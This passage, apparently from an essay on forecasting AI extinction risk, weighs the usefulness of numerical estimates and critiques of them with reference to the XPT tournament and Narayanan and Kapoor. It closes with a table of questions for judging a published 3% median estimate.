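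Numbers also make beliefs easier to check. Defenders of numerical estimates give the example of two people, one who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance and would rise only to 10.2%. The example is meant to show that numbers convey much more than words like "unlikely", but it also contains a contradiction that its defenders didn't mention. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the first person's estimate. If she had said only that the risk was tiny but that an attack would worry her, nobody could have caught the mistake.

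A third reply is that changes in a forecast are informative. On Metaculus, the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for tracking forecasts of events that are weeks away, but much weaker evidence for tracking forecasts of AI extinction, where nobody can check the changes afterwards.

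Noise reduction answers some of the critics' points. An organiser can measure and reduce the part of the enormous spread in estimates that comes from moods, misreadings and answer formats. She can also publish everyone's reasons, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask. They praise the XPT for doing this. Another of their readers asked whether an AI risk estimate should include the safety work that companies will do anyway. If the question doesn't specify this, two forecasters with the same beliefs may give different numbers, and better wording would fix that.

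Noise reduction doesn't supply the past cases or theory that AI risk estimates lack, and it can't correct for who takes part. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who become AI researchers or take up forecasting are more worried about AI than average, and that stating a high chance of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They give less attention to errors in the other direction, which experts can also share, as the LEAP panel's underestimates of AI progress show. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect published medians to anchor later forecasters. If that happens, a policymaker who takes narrowing estimates as a sign of progress will be mistaken.

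The critics have a strong case when they object to a government treating a 3% estimate of extinction risk as a measurement and multiplying it by eight billion lives. Their case is weaker against using the estimates to find out which beliefs divide people, or to check whether a policy would be worthwhile at both 0.1% and 10%. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and say they don't object to extinction forecasts in principle.

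### Questions to ask of a published estimate

Readers can learn a lot about a published estimate by asking how it was produced. The table applies six such questions to the median estimate from AI experts in the XPT, a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100.

| Question | Answer for the 3% |
|---|---|
| Who answered? | 29 AI experts, in a tournament where about half of all experts dropped out |
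| How separately did they work? | Alone at first, then in teams, then with the other group |
| In how many wordings? | One in the tournament; a looser question in a later survey gave 2% |
| How did the organisers pool the answers? | They took the median |
| How large was the spread? | The middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12% |
| Which resolved questions can test the panel? | 38 by 2025; the experts underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology |

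Someone judging a panel's agreement should ask whether its members had seen earlier estimates and what they said before any discussion. Thirty people who relied on the same few sources may provide only about as much evidence as three independent people. If the publisher can't say how the panel worked, the reader should give its agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1 and not change their opinion of the estimate.

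A spokesperson might shorten all this to "experts say there is a 3% chance that AI will wipe us out". A statement that claims no more than the tournament showed would be longer:

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 29 AI experts estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They answered alone, then discussed the question for several months. Their median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among 88 superforecasters was 0.38%, and the two groups did not reach agreement. Experts in the tournament underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved, but those questions did not test their estimates of extinction, so we do not know whether 3% is too high or too low.
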